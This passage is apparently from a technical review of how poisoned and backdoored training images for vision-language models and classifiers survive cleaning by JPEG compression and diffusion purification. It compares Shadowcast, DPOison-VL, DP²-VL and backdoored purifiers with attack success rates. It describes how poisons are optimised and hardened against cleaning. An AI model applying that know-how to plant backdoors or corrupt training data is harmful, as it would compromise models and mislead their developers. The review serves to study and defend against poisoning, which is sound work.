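Sun and colleagues' method, SSNI, sets a noise level for each image from a default level and the length of the image's score, then purifies the image as usual. The score, computed by a neural network, is the direction in which a small change would make the image more typical of natural images. Its length indicates how unusual the image is. In Sun and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, the length grew with the size of the perturbation.

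*Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes DiffCAP, which adds noise to an image in small steps and computes a vision encoder's features after each step. Once the similarity between two successive sets of features reaches a threshold, DiffCAP stops adding noise and denoises the image. To set the threshold, the defender adds noise to pairs of clean and attacked images until the two groups' similarity scores look alike, then uses the clean group's average score at that point.

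Stable features are not necessarily correct features, however. A poison could keep its false features through the first few steps, and DiffCAP would stop too early. Fu and colleagues prove that enough noise brings back the right label, but the condition behind the proof amounts to

$$\sigma \ge \frac{2\lVert \delta \rVert}{\Phi^{-1}(p_1) - \Phi^{-1}(p_2)}$$

Here $p_1$ is the minimum probability that a classifier gives the right label to a noisy copy of the clean image, $p_2$ is the maximum probability for any other label, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For a 336 by 336 image perturbed by the full budget, $\sigma$ would have to be about 16 if $p_1$ were 99% and $p_2$ were 1%. No classifier is that accurate under so much noise, so the guarantee does not cover such an image.

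*Divide and Conquer* (Pei, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) varies the amount of noise within an image. It adds strong noise inside a mask covering the regions where the classifier's activations are strongest, and weak noise outside. The diffusion model first regenerates only the masked regions, using the surroundings as a guide, until the noise there falls to the level outside. It then denoises the whole image. The reasoning is that perturbations do the most harm in the masked regions. But a clean-label poison can alter every pixel, including those outside the mask, and the attacker is trying to mislead the network that produces the mask.

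Lin and colleagues compared these designs in front of Qwen3-VL-8B, against attackers who did not know the defence:

| Purifier | Extra input | Noise level | Correct, clean shop pages | Correct, attacked pages (up to 64 levels) | Score, attacked text photos (up to 8 levels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed level | none | 0.175 | 90.5% | 75.0% | not reported |
| SSNI | score network | 0.048 on average (attacked pages) | 90.5% | 56.7% | 84.7% |
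| DiffCAP | encoder, threshold | set by stopping rule | 92.0% | 30.0% | 60.6% |
| Divide and Conquer, four steps | mask | 0.4 inside, 0.2 outside | 90.0% | 87.5% | 87.6% |

On the shop pages, the fixed noise level matched SSNI's clean accuracy and stopped more attacks. SSNI added too little noise because smooth perturbations resembled ordinary content and raised the score network's estimate by only about 1%. The mask in Divide and Conquer contributed little. Without it, the method still scored 84.2% on the attacked pages, within the margin of error of its score with the mask.

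These were attacks on a finished model, and the shop-page perturbations were eight times the usual poisoning budget. With perturbations of 8 levels, SSNI came close to Divide and Conquer. Estimating the noise level may therefore work better against ordinary poisons than the shop-page results suggest. However, a poisoner could try to lower the estimate, which isn't possible with a fixed level because it doesn't depend on the input.

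### Resizing or tiling

Many diffusion purifiers accept only one image size, often 256 by 256 pixels. The simplest solution is to shrink the image to that size, purify it and enlarge it again for the vision encoder. If the encoder takes 336 by 336 pixels, the purified image has only 58% as many, and enlarging it cannot restore the missing detail. That detail includes fine print, and in Lin and colleagues' tests resizing reduced accuracy on text far more than purifying at full size did.

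Lin and colleagues instead keep the image at its original resolution and cut it into tiles of 256 by 256 pixels. Each tile starts 224 pixels after the previous one, so adjacent tiles overlap by 32 pixels. The purifier processes each tile separately and blends the overlaps gradually to hide the seams. A 336 by 336 image needs four tiles.

Tiling keeps small details at their original size, but the diffusion model has to restore each tile without seeing the rest of the picture. More overlap between tiles may also lower accuracy. The VLM answered correctly on 85.0% to 87.5% of attacked pages when tiles started every 224 or 256 pixels, compared with 74.2% when they started every 128 pixels. This may be because blending several purified versions of the same pixel averages out their random differences and leaves the perturbation they share. With only 60 pages, the drop could also be partly chance.

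### Purifying without long sampling

A vector-quantised autoencoder uses a bottleneck instead of noise. *PUREVQ-GAN* (Branch, Pooladzandi and colleagues, 2025) encodes a 32 by 32 image as an 8 by 8 grid of feature vectors and replaces each vector with the nearest of 512 learned ones. A decoder then rebuilds the image in a single pass. During training, a second network learns to distinguish real images from rebuilt ones, which pushes the decoder towards sharp results. A perturbation too small to change which learned vector is nearest disappears entirely, but one that does change it can have a larger effect than before, as with JPEG's rounding.

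In their classifier tests, this reduced the success of three poisoning attacks to below 2%. The bottleneck describes each image with 64 choices among 512 vectors, which takes 576 bits, compared with 24,576 bits for the uncompressed image. Branch and colleagues report a reconstruction quality above 40 decibels, equivalent to an average error of less than three grey levels. 576 bits seems too few to describe an unfamiliar photo that accurately. The network may have partly memorised its training images, which were also the images it purified. If so, its results are weak evidence of how well it would work on new photos. A 336 by 336 image also has far more detail to encode.

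### When the purifier learns from poisoned data

Branch and colleagues trained their purifier on images that included the poisons, which made up 1% of the set. They argue that this is safe because the purifier learns what natural images look like from the 99% that are clean.

A diffusion purifier can still preserve a perturbation when most of its training images are clean. Li, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Watch the Watcher! Backdoor Attacks on Security-Enhancing Diffusion Models*, fine-tuned a purifier on CIFAR-10 images, a few of which carried a faint pattern across the whole picture. The purifier learned to keep the pattern as part of the image. After purification, a classifier mislabeled 41.5% of images with the pattern when 0.3% of the fine-tuning images were poisoned, and 79.1% when 2% were, compared with 11.6% for an untampered purifier. Accuracy on clean images stayed near 89% throughout.

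The pattern was the same on every image, which made it easy to learn. When Li and colleagues directly trained a backdoored purifier with a different pattern for each image, training often collapsed, and accuracy on clean images fell to 47.6% or lower. They suggest that such patterns resemble random noise too closely. Feature-matching poisons such as Shadowcast also perturb each image differently, so they may be less likely to corrupt a purifier by accident. An attacker who expects the defender to train a purifier on the collected images could add a shared pattern on purpose.

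*ECLIPSE* (2024) avoids the problem by expanding a small set of images known to be clean and training its denoiser on the expanded set. It also adds a correction step for poison that survives the denoising. Hong and colleagues use an off-the-shelf model that is likewise never trained on the suspect dataset, but the defender must trust whoever published the model. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues tampered with the diffusion model, and accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images fell by less than one percentage point, so a defender who checked only that accuracy would have no reason to reject the model.

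## Attack success after cleaning in vision-language fine-tuning

Very few studies have cleaned poisoned images, fine-tuned a VLM on them and measured how well the poison still worked. Xu and colleagues did this with JPEG, as did Jian and Yang, while Miao and colleagues tested both JPEG and DiffPure. Across the first two studies, the attack still worked after JPEG compression in five of the seven tasks. Miao and colleagues found that DiffPure, at its better setting, reduced the poison's effect slightly more than JPEG did, but by less than a third. The experiments differ in how many images were poisoned and which ones the researchers cleaned, so their results can't be compared directly.

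### JPEG on every training image

In the earliest test, from 2024, Xu and colleagues JPEG-compressed every image in their Shadowcast training sets, clean and poisoned, before fine-tuning LLaVA-1.5-7B. The attack remained effective in three of the four tasks, even though they had made the poisoned images without accounting for JPEG. When they added a differentiable approximation of JPEG to the optimisation, success rates rose in most cases.

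The paper's discussion of this result omits the JPEG quality and the task in which the attack failed. The result is hard to use without the quality setting, because a perturbation that moves every coefficient by 8 survives in 21 of the 64 brightness coefficients at quality 75 and in none at quality 10. Success in three out of four tasks at quality 75 would be weak evidence that the attack works against a defender who compresses harder.

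They also set no threshold for calling an attack effective, and the four tasks start from different baselines. In the video game task, even perfect cleaning would leave the measured success rate near 50%, the baseline for a model trained on clean data.

Xu and colleagues separately trained with random resizing and cropping, a routine way to vary training images. The attack remained effective in all four tasks, even when they had not prepared the poisoned images for these changes. JPEG compression therefore weakened the attack at least a little more than resizing and cropping, which move the perturbation around but leave most of it intact.

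### JPEG in preference tuning

In work published in October 2026, Jian and Yang optimise their poison so that training on it pushes the model's weights in the direction that makes the attacker's answer about concept A more likely, whereas Shadowcast's poison imitates the features of A. They fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-2B on 12,283 clean preference pairs plus roughly 120 to 980 poisoned ones (1% to 8% of the clean count). Before training, they compressed only the poisoned images, at a fixed JPEG quality that they don't specify.

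Attack success after cleaning depended on the task. When the attacker wanted Donald Trump identified as Joe Biden, success was still high at moderate poison rates. Making the model call a red traffic light green took a higher poison rate than without cleaning, but the attack still reached substantial success. Making it call a red car blue rarely worked after compression, even with many poisoned images. A model trained on the same kind of data without perturbations gave the attacker's answer on at most 1% of test images, so the successes in the first two tasks came from poison that survived cleaning.

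The car task was also the hardest for the attacker before compression, even though its poison rate was 5%, compared with 2% in the other two tasks. Jian and Yang suggest that the car perturbations were less robust to the loss of frequency detail. Perturbation size can't explain the difference, because the root-mean-square change was almost the same in all three tasks (0.0190 to 0.0194). Colour may also matter, because the car and traffic-light tasks both depend on it and JPEG usually stores it at a lower resolution than brightness. Jian and Yang didn't measure how much of each perturbation was in the colour channels, so this is only a guess.

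Their theory suggests why compression might raise the number of poisons an attacker needs without stopping the attack. Let $\bar\psi_p$ be the average push that a poisoned pair gives the model towards the attacker's answer at the start of training, and $\bar\psi_c$ the average push from a clean pair. If $\kappa$ is a push large enough to guarantee that the model ends up preferring the attacker's answer, and $\bar\psi_c < \kappa < \bar\psi_p$, the attack is certain to succeed when

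$$\rho > \frac{\kappa - \bar\psi_c}{\bar\psi_p - \kappa}$$

where $\rho$ is the number of poisons divided by the number of clean pairs.

Suppose that $\bar\psi_c = 0$, $\kappa = 1$ and $\bar\psi_p = 51$. Then a poison rate of 2% is enough to guarantee success. If JPEG removes half of the poisons' push, the rate needed for this guarantee rises to about 4%, and if it removes three quarters, to about 8.5%. Once the push falls below $\kappa$, the formula no longer guarantees success at any rate. The traffic-light task resembles the middle of this range, and the car task resembles the end. But Jian and Yang did not measure the push after compression, and their condition is sufficient but not necessary for success.

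When the poisoned images were randomly resized or cropped, the attack still succeeded about 90% of the time on the Trump and Biden task with 3% poison, and about as often on the traffic-light task with 4%.

### What follows from compressing only the poisons

A real defender can't compress only the poisoned images without first finding them. Jian and Yang tested three filters that detect unusual images in the feature space of a CLIP encoder. When the best filter flagged the most suspicious 10% of the data, it caught 12.9% of the poisoned images in the car and traffic-light tasks, compared with the 10% expected from random selection. With a smaller encoder, the same filter caught 8.5%.

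Compressing only the poisoned images is still a reasonable way to measure what JPEG does to them. The clean images, compressed or not, probably do little to counteract the attack, because most have nothing to do with Trump, cars or traffic lights.

Jian and Yang's experiment is a poor measure of how much JPEG compression reduces accuracy on clean inputs, because at least 92% of the training pairs in every run had uncompressed images. They found that accuracy on photos of the untargeted concept stayed stable, and they conclude that JPEG doesn't substantially affect benign behaviour. But a model trained on a fully compressed dataset could lose accuracy that this experiment would not detect. Xu and colleagues did compress the whole dataset, but the benchmark scores they report come from models trained on uncompressed images.

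The experiment also favoured the attacker, who had the exact weights of the model the victim would train. When Jian and Yang used poisons made for Qwen3-VL-2B to train the 8B version, attack success without compression fell to between 15% and 42%. They did not test JPEG on these transferred poisons.

### A poison that protects private photos

Miao and colleagues provide the most detailed figures, but in their experiment the poisoner owns private photos and wants to stop a stranger from captioning them with names and fine-tuning a VLM on them. The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the VLM correctly identifies the person, so a higher rate after JPEG or DiffPure means the cleaning worked better.

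The poison, DP²-VL, has no second concept B. Let $z = P(F(x))$ be the features of the original photo after the connector, $z'$ those of the poisoned photo, and $\bar z$ a rescaled copy of $-z$, which points the opposite way. The method looks for a photo $x'$, within 8/255 of the original, that minimises

$$e^{\alpha \cos(z',\, z)} - \beta \log\!\left(\frac{\cos(z',\, \bar z) + 1}{2} + \xi\right)$$

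with $\alpha = 10$, $\beta = 1$ and a very small $\xi$ to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. The first term is large while the features still point in the original direction, and the second is large until they point the other way. Fine-tuning then links the person's name to features that an ordinary photo of that person doesn't produce. When a user uploads a new photo, the model has learned nothing useful about it.

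Miao and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B with LoRA on photos and synthetic pictures of ten people. They included the synthetic pictures because a malicious user could generate them to enlarge a small collection. They cleaned the poisoned images before training, then tested the model on new photos. They used brief prompts that requested only a description of the image and complex prompts with direct questions about the person, such as their profession.

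To express how much of the poison's effect a cleaning method undid, let $a_{\text{clean}}$, $a_{\text{poisoned}}$ and $a_{\text{cleaned}}$ be the identification rates after training on clean photos, on poisoned photos, and on poisoned photos that have been through the cleaning step. The recovered share is

$$R = \frac{a_{\text{cleaned}} - a_{\text{poisoned}}}{a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{poisoned}}}$$

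With JPEG at quality 75 and brief prompts, for example, $R = (16.50 - 2.14)/(94.00 - 2.14)$, or about 16%.

| Training photos | Identified, brief prompts | Recovered | Identified, complex prompts | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.00% | – | 95.21% | – |
| Poisoned | 2.14% | 0% | 7.19% | 0% |
| Poisoned, JPEG quality 75 | 16.50% | 16% | 19.33% | 14% |
| Poisoned, JPEG quality 50 | 24.40% | 24% | 27.55% | 23% |
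| Poisoned, DiffPure 100 steps | 28.15% | 28% | 31.42% | 28% |
| Poisoned, DiffPure 250 steps | 22.30% | 22% | 26.80% | 22% |

At least 72% of the poison's effect remained in every case. The setting mattered about as much as the method. JPEG at quality 50 removed more of the effect than DiffPure with 250 steps and nearly as much as DiffPure with 100 steps.

The differences between neighbouring rows are small for an experiment of this size. For example, DiffPure with 100 steps beat JPEG at quality 50 by 3.75 percentage points. The identity dataset has 250 photos, including those used for training. Even if all 250 had been test photos with one answer each, the standard error of the difference between two such attack success rates would be about 4 points.

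The other scenarios support this order. Miao and colleagues also tested photos of people with their belongings, classmates, colleagues, partners, relatives and friends, and measured how often the model identified the person and how often it named the right relationship or possession. Together with the identity scenario, this gives 26 comparisons across the two kinds of prompt. DiffPure with 100 steps beat JPEG at quality 50 in all 26, and JPEG beat DiffPure with 250 steps in 24. The comparisons are not independent, because the two rates in each scenario come from the same photos, but a pattern this consistent is unlikely to be due to chance.

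Cleaning let the model identify people far more often in some scenarios than in others. After DiffPure with 100 steps and brief prompts, the model identified the person in 32.4% of cases in the belongings scenario, 32.3% in the friends scenario, and 5.2% in the family scenario.

### How the paper's wording compares with its figures

Miao and colleagues write that JPEG preserves part of the protection, but with brief prompts it preserves most of it, about 84% at quality 75 and 76% at quality 50. They describe the effect of diffusion purification as more noticeable, and at 100 steps its recovery was about four percentage points higher than that of JPEG at quality 50.

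In their limitations section, they go further and write that stronger purification substantially reduces the shift in the model's features and partially restores the ability to learn private information. "Partially" fits the figures, but "stronger" is misleading for DiffPure, because 250 steps restored less than 100 steps did in all 26 comparisons. Their results section is also wrong to describe the extra steps as bringing limited additional recovery, since they brought none.

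The same figures are more worrying for the owner of the photos. DiffPure raised the rate at which the model identifies a person from 2% to 28%, which is a serious privacy problem and means the poison protects the photos less well. But a defender who wants to remove a poison before fine-tuning is aiming for a result close to training on clean photos, and none of the four settings came near it.

### Lost faces or surviving poison

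The recovered share doesn't show why the cleaned photos were still poor training material. Some of the perturbation may have survived, or the cleaning may have damaged the faces the model was supposed to learn. Miao and colleagues suggest that such damage limited the benefit of 250 DiffPure steps. If these are timesteps on the usual scale of 1,000, the noise has a standard deviation of about 43 grey levels at 100 steps and 122 at 250. At 250 steps, the diffusion model has to generate new detail for much of the face, and the result may look like someone else.

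Fine-tuning on unperturbed photos that had been through the same cleaning would separate the two explanations, but the paper does not report such a test. If DiffPure with 100 steps had lowered the rate on unperturbed photos from 94% to, say, 60%, then 60% would be the best that removing the perturbation could achieve, and the 28.15% in the table would be 45% of the possible recovery. The calculated shares are therefore a fair measure of how useful the cleaned photos were, but they may underestimate how much of the perturbation DiffPure removed.

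Lost facial detail matters less for JPEG at quality 75, which usually leaves a photo looking almost unchanged. It is unlikely to account for much of the gap between 16.50% and 94.00%, so most of the poison probably survived compression.

In the feature plots, DiffPure brought the poisoned photos closer to the clean ones than JPEG did, but it raised the identification rate by only a few points more than JPEG. DiffPure may have moved the features most of the way back to those of the clean photos while removing what distinguishes one face from another, or the plots may not have shown a remaining difference that affected training.

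### Blur did more than either purifier

Miao and colleagues also tried simpler operations on the photos. A 5 by 5 Gaussian blur raised the identification rate to 32.40% with brief prompts and 38.60% with complex ones, recovering 33% and 36% respectively. This was more than JPEG or DiffPure recovered at any setting, even though the poison had been optimised to withstand blur. A 3 by 3 blur recovered 14% and 13%.

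Miao and colleagues observed that after heavy blur the fine-tuned model tended to repeat what it had memorised regardless of the picture. Such a model could sometimes name the person in a test photo correctly without having learned to recognise the face, which would inflate the attack success rate. Checking how often it gives the same name for photos of strangers would expose this. They report the behaviour only for heavy blur, so it is unclear whether it also inflated the rates after JPEG and DiffPure.

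Adding weak Gaussian noise, with no denoising afterwards, raised the rate to 20.09%, slightly above JPEG at quality 75. Doubling the noise lowered the rate to 15.00%. Random cropping gave 18.89%, while covering part of the photo gave 6.67% and resizing only 3.33%. The weak effect of resizing is partly expected, because the poison's optimisation included random resizing.

### Why the experiments are hard to compare

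The table below shows the main differences in design. The poison rates are relative to the amount of clean data.

| | Shadowcast | DPOison-VL | DP²-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen3-VL-2B | LLaVA-1.5-7B |
| Type of training | Image descriptions | Preference pairs | Photos with names and relationships |
| Poison rate | 0.1% to 5.7% | 1% to 8% | All photos poisoned |
| Images cleaned | All | Poisons only | All |
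| Cleaning | JPEG, quality not stated | JPEG, quality not stated | JPEG 75 and 50, DiffPure 100 and 250 |
| Hardened in advance against | Nothing | Nothing | Blur, noise, resizing, cropping, covering |
| Result | Effective in three of four tasks | Two tasks strong, one weak | 14% to 28% of the effect undone |

How many images a cleaning method must clean depends on how many poisoned images the poisoning method needs. Shadowcast needs only a few working poisons, while DP²-VL needs almost every photo to stay poisoned. Miao and colleagues tested DP²-VL on mixes of clean and poisoned photos. With brief prompts, the model still identified the person in 84.62% of cases when 20% of the photos were poisoned and in 50.69% when 80% were. The rate fell to 2.14% only when every photo was poisoned.

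A purifier that perfectly cleaned four out of five poisoned images and left the fifth unchanged would look excellent against DP²-VL but nearly useless against Shadowcast. In a fully poisoned DP²-VL collection, it would leave 20% of the photos poisoned, which would undo about 90% of the poison's effect. Applied to 200 Shadowcast poisons, it would leave 40 intact, more than the 30 that gave Xu and colleagues a success rate above 60% in the Trump and Biden task.

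Real purifiers change every image a little instead of cleaning some completely, so this example only illustrates the difference in what each poison requires. Purifying all the photos with DiffPure at its better setting led to a lower identification rate (28.15%) than replacing a fifth of the poisoned photos with clean ones (50.69%), even though the example suggests that DP²-VL should have been the easier poison for a purifier to defeat.

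The need to preserve faces in DP²-VL has the opposite effect, because it makes any loss of detail harmful. A purified Shadowcast poison, by contrast, only has to become a usable photo of Joe Biden or a fuel light, and the model has probably seen many of those before.

The other is that Miao and colleagues hardened their poison. At each step of the optimisation, they applied one or more randomly chosen changes from a list of blur, noise, resizing, cropping and covering part of the photo, and kept perturbations that still worked. The list didn't include JPEG or diffusion, but JPEG removes fine detail, as blur does, and DiffPure begins by adding noise. The paper doesn't report JPEG and DiffPure results for an unhardened version, so it is unknown how much the hardening contributed. The two other studies tested their unhardened poisons only against JPEG.

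So none of these three papers tests diffusion purification on an unhardened Shadowcast-type poison. This combination is the most relevant to a developer who collects captioned pictures from the web, because the attacker would be a stranger contributing a small number of images.

### Other attacks on VLM training

*To See is Not to Learn* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) introduces MMGuard, which is designed to make published image-text data useless for fine-tuning. It perturbs images to make each training example very easy to fit, so the model learns to rely on the perturbation and performs worse on ordinary images. Zhao, Tan and colleagues report that the protection was robust to the countermeasures they tested, which included data transformations and purification.

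That outcome is limited evidence about image cleaning, because MMGuard also inserts a short trigger into the text of each example and trains the model to attend to it. An image purifier doesn't change the text, so the model could still learn the shortcut from the trigger even if the purifier removed the entire perturbation.

Papers on attacks often test defences other than image cleaning. *CBV* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes a clean-label backdoor that makes a VLM identify people as dogs whenever a faint pattern covers the test image. With 5% poisoned data, the attack succeeded on 84% to 88% of triggered images in a captioning task across four VLMs. The defences it describes either remove neurons from the trained model or try to detect the backdoor and its trigger. Removing up to 10% of the neurons had no effect on the attack, and a method that tries to reconstruct the trigger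 detected about 30% of the backdoors.

Results for Shadowcast poisons might not carry over to the attack by Guo and colleagues, which uses a diffusion model to redraw the most important region of each training photo so that it looks natural but its features resemble those of a triggered image. The changes are much larger than a limit of 8 grey levels allows, and they come from the same kind of model that DiffPure uses to make images look natural, so DiffPure could well leave them in place.

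Most experiments with diffusion purification for VLMs, including those of Fu and colleagues, clean the images that users send to a trained model. A method that works there may still fail on training data. At test time, cleaning only has to move one image back to the correct side of a decision boundary. During fine-tuning, the model trains on many poisoned images, and any part of the perturbation that survives cleaning in all of them can add up, while random errors introduced by JPEG or the diffusion model tend to cancel.

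The benchmarks also lack defence tests. *BackdoorVLM* (2025) compares 12 attacks on two VLMs but, by its own account, lacks robust support for studying defences. Its results also show why tests of cleaning need an uncleaned baseline. With about 1% poisoned data and no defence, Shadowcast succeeded on 0.0% of test images in both LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The paper attributes this to the task, which replaced one concept with another from an unrelated category, while Shadowcast was designed for similar concepts. A developer who applied JPEG in that setting and measured only the final model would find no successful attacks and might credit the compression.

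## Evidence from image classifiers and image generators

Researchers have tested image cleaning much more thoroughly on image classifiers than on VLMs, and it has worked far better on classifiers. On CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training photos in ten classes, both JPEG and diffusion denoising made several strong poisoning attacks almost completely ineffective. Cleaning often worked less well with larger photos, more poisons or a frozen network, which may help explain why VLMs are harder to protect.

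### Denoising a poisoned CIFAR-10

Hong and colleagues ran each attack 100 times, with a different target photo each time. The attacker could alter up to 500 training photos, or 1% of the training set. The defender denoised the whole set in one step before training. They let the attacker change pixels by up to 16 grey levels rather than the usual 8, because attacks limited to 8 were mostly too weak in this setting to test a defence. They also tried a Euclidean limit, which restricts the norm of the whole change to a photo, so an attacker can change some pixels a lot and leave others alone.

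Bullseye Polytope, like Shadowcast, relies on the features of a network that the attacker knows. It surrounds the target photo's features with those of the poisons, so that the fine-tuned model assigns the target to the poisons' class. The other two attacks in the table are meant for training from scratch. Witches' Brew chooses perturbations that shift the model's weights toward mislabeling the target. Sleeper Agent plants a backdoor that a trigger activates.

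The table gives attack success, followed by test accuracy in parentheses, for attackers who knew the victim's architecture.

| Attack | Training | Budget | No defence | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullseye Polytope | Fine-tuning | 16 levels per pixel | 100% (93.5%) | 0% (93.3%) | 0% (92.7%) |
| Bullseye Polytope | Fine-tuning | Euclidean | 100% (93.5%) | 4% (93.3%) | 0% (92.6%) |
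| Witches' Brew | From scratch | 16 levels per pixel | 65% (92.3%) | 9% (86.5%) | 3% (71.9%) |
| Witches' Brew | From scratch | Euclidean | 71% (92.2%) | 54% (86.4%) | 10% (72.3%) |
| Sleeper Agent | From scratch | 16 levels per pixel | 35% (92.4%) | 17% (86.1%) | 8% (73.0%) |
| Sleeper Agent | From scratch | Euclidean | 40.5% (92.4%) | 66.5% (84.4%) | 19.5% (71.8%) |

In fine-tuning, weak denoising stopped Bullseye Polytope almost completely and lowered accuracy by 0.2 percentage points. Training from scratch was harder to protect, especially under the Euclidean budget, where denoising at σ = 0.1 raised Sleeper Agent's success rate from 40.5% to 66.5%. With 100 runs per figure, that rise is almost four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance. Hong and colleagues don't discuss it. One guess is that the attacker used the budget for a few strong changes, which the denoiser kept as image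 content while blurring the detail the classifier would otherwise have learned from.

Accuracy falls less when the model has less to learn from the purified photos. When Hong and colleagues started from a classifier pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a large photo collection, denoising at σ = 0.25 lowered accuracy from 86.6% to 79.0%, compared with a drop from 92.3% to 71.9% for the classifier trained from scratch in the table. Pretraining also weakened Witches' Brew, which succeeded on 14% of targets without the defence and on none with it. Because VLMs are also fine-tuned from a pretrained model, the from-scratch results probably overstate the loss a VLM would have on a task of similar difficulty.

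On Tiny ImageNet, whose photos are 64 by 64 pixels, Bullseye Polytope still succeeded on 100% of targets at σ = 0.1, the noise level that had stopped it on CIFAR-10. Hong and colleagues report that σ = 0.25 reduced its success rate to 10–15%. These figures may come from fewer than 100 runs, since 100 runs couldn't produce nearby results such as 33.3%.

### What the certificate guarantees

Hong and colleagues also prove a guarantee about a vote among many models. Each model trains on its own noised and denoised copy of the dataset, and the most common label wins. If a large enough majority agrees on a test photo, no poisoner whose changes stay within a radius $R$ can alter the outcome:

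$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here $p$ is a lower bound on the probability that such a model chooses the winning label, and it must be above one half. $R$ limits the poisoner's combined changes across all training photos. The argument adapts randomised smoothing, a technique that adds noise to test images. If large random changes to the training data rarely alter the label, a much smaller deliberate change can't alter the majority's choice.

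Each noisy copy of the dataset yields one vote, so a defender has to train many models to show that $p$ is high. If all $n$ models agree, the defender can conclude with 99.9% confidence that $p$ is at least $0.001^{1/n}$. For ten models this bound is 0.501, and $R$ is practically zero. For 100 models it is 0.933, which gives $R = 1.5\sigma$, and for 10,000 it is 0.9993, which gives $R = 3.2\sigma$. Hong and colleagues trained 10,000 small CIFAR-10 classifiers in 1.7 GPU days, at 15 seconds each.

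Even so, the guarantee covers very little. If a poisoner changes every value of one CIFAR-10 photo by 16 levels, the change has a norm of 3.48 with pixels scaled from 0 to 1. At σ = 1.0, with 10,000 unanimous models, $R$ would be 3.2, too small to cover even one such photo, and the attacks used up to 500. In practice, denoising stopped attacks far outside the certified range. Hong and colleagues conclude that either current attacks don't use their full budget or a more careful proof could certify more. The certificate also excludes backdoors, because a backdoor attacker alters the test photo as well.

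This kind of certificate is impractical for a VLM. If one fine-tuning run took an hour, 10,000 runs would take 417 days one after another. The developer would then have to keep all the models, put every question to each of them, and sort their free-form answers into fixed labels to count the votes. The larger images add to the difficulty, since a change of 8 levels throughout a single 336 by 336 photo has a norm of 18.3. The developer can still purify the dataset once and train a single model, but this provides no guarantee.

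### JPEG and diffusion on the same poisons

Branch and colleagues compared their autoencoder with JPEG and diffusion on CIFAR-10, using three attacks: Witches' Brew, Bullseye Polytope and Narcissus. Narcissus is a backdoor attack that adds a faint pattern to training photos of one class, and later to test photos that the attacker wants the model to put in that class. Without a defence, the three attacks succeeded in 44% to 46% of cases. JPEG and diffusion each reduced the rate to 0% for Witches' Brew and Bullseye Polytope. For Narcissus, JPEG reduced it to 1.78% and diffusion to 1.64%.

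*PureGen* (Bhat, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) had already published identical figures for JPEG and diffusion, so the two papers provide one set of measurements. For JPEG, Bhat and colleagues tried four quality settings and reported the one with the best trade-off for each attack, which was 25 for Witches' Brew, 50 for Bullseye Polytope and 75 for Narcissus. A defender who doesn't know the attack couldn't choose this way, but that hardly mattered here because quality 50 brought the success rates of all three attacks below 2%. In training from scratch, quality 50 lowered accuracy by about three points, one point less than diffusion did.

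JPEG compression was much less effective against the Narcissus attack once Bhat and colleagues strengthened it. In CIFAR-10, poisoning 10% of the training set means poisoning every photo of one class.

| Budget and share poisoned | No defence | JPEG 75 | JPEG 25 | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 levels, 1% | 40.3% | 1.7% | 1.8% | 1.7% |
| 8 levels, 10% | 96.3% | 57.0% | 17.0% | 6.4% |
| 16 levels, 1% | 83.6% | 34.1% | 11.9% | 5.2% |
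| 16 levels, 10% | 99.4% | 92.0% | 79.3% | 69.4% |

JPEG and diffusion therefore performed about equally well only against the weakest version of the attack. The two intermediate versions succeeded less than half as often after diffusion as after JPEG at quality 25. Neither method was adequate against the strongest version.

Bhat and colleagues also tested Bullseye Polytope in linear transfer, where training adjusts only the last layer of a pretrained network. This resembles fine-tuning a VLM with a frozen encoder.

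| Network | Attacker's knowledge | No defence | JPEG 75 | JPEG 50 | JPEG 25 | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 10% poisoned | Not known | 93.8% | 16.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DenseNet-121, 10% poisoned | Not known | 73.5% | 27.1% | 12.5% | 0% | 0% |
| MobileNetV2, 10% poisoned | Architecture used to make the poisons | 81.3% | 68.8% | 12.5% | 2.1% | 0% |
| ResNet-18, 1% poisoned | Known | 98.0% | 36.0% | 16.0% | 8.0% | 9.0% |

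JPEG at quality 75 was least effective on MobileNetV2, the architecture used to make the poisons, where 85% of the original attack success remained. On ResNet-18, 37% remained when the attacker knew the network and 18% when the attacker didn't. When training also adjusted the earlier layers, quality 75 cut Bullseye Polytope's success rate from 46% to 4%. Coarser compression removed most of the difference, but it could greatly reduce accuracy. In the last row of the table, accuracy fell from 70.1% without a defence to 50.4% at quality 25 and 54.5% with diffusion.

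JPEG also did less well on other datasets. On CINIC-10, which has more varied photos of the same size as CIFAR-10, Narcissus still succeeded 18.9% of the time on average after compression, and 92.1% of the time for the worst class. Diffusion reduced these figures to 4.8% and 7.7%. On Tiny ImageNet, JPEG lowered the success of Witches' Brew from 26% to 10%, and diffusion lowered it to zero. However, diffusion also reduced accuracy more on Tiny ImageNet, from 65.2% to 50.5%, compared with 60.0% for JPEG.

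### Poisons that ruin overall accuracy

*ECLIPSE* deals with poisons that lower a classifier's overall accuracy. The attacker perturbs every training photo, and the model learns the perturbations as a shortcut instead of the photos' content. A defence works if the trained model classifies clean test photos accurately. The table shows test accuracy on CIFAR-10 for five of the poisons. Accuracy was 94.95% without poison or defence.

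| Poison | Type of pattern | No defence | Diffusion alone | JPEG | ECLIPSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EM | Smooth | 17.6% | 27.5% | 78.4% | 82.8% |
| LSP | Smooth | 24.5% | 39.9% | 79.6% | 84.6% |
| SEP | Fine, robust | 9.0% | 45.0% | 80.9% | 82.9% |
| TAP | Fine, fragile | 26.2% | 86.6% | 80.8% | 86.1% |
| AR | Fine, fragile | 10.6% | 84.0% | 81.4% | 87.3% |

Diffusion alone removed almost all the effect of some poisons but barely reduced that of others. The paper's explanation is that a little noise hides fine patterns, while enough noise to hide smooth ones would also ruin the photo. SEP is a fine pattern, but what remained of it after denoising looked much like the photo's own features. After denoising, ECLIPSE therefore converts 40% of the photos to greyscale, because smooth perturbations are mostly in the colours, and adds weak random noise to all of them. Without this added noise,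 accuracy under SEP fell from 82.9% to 41.3%.

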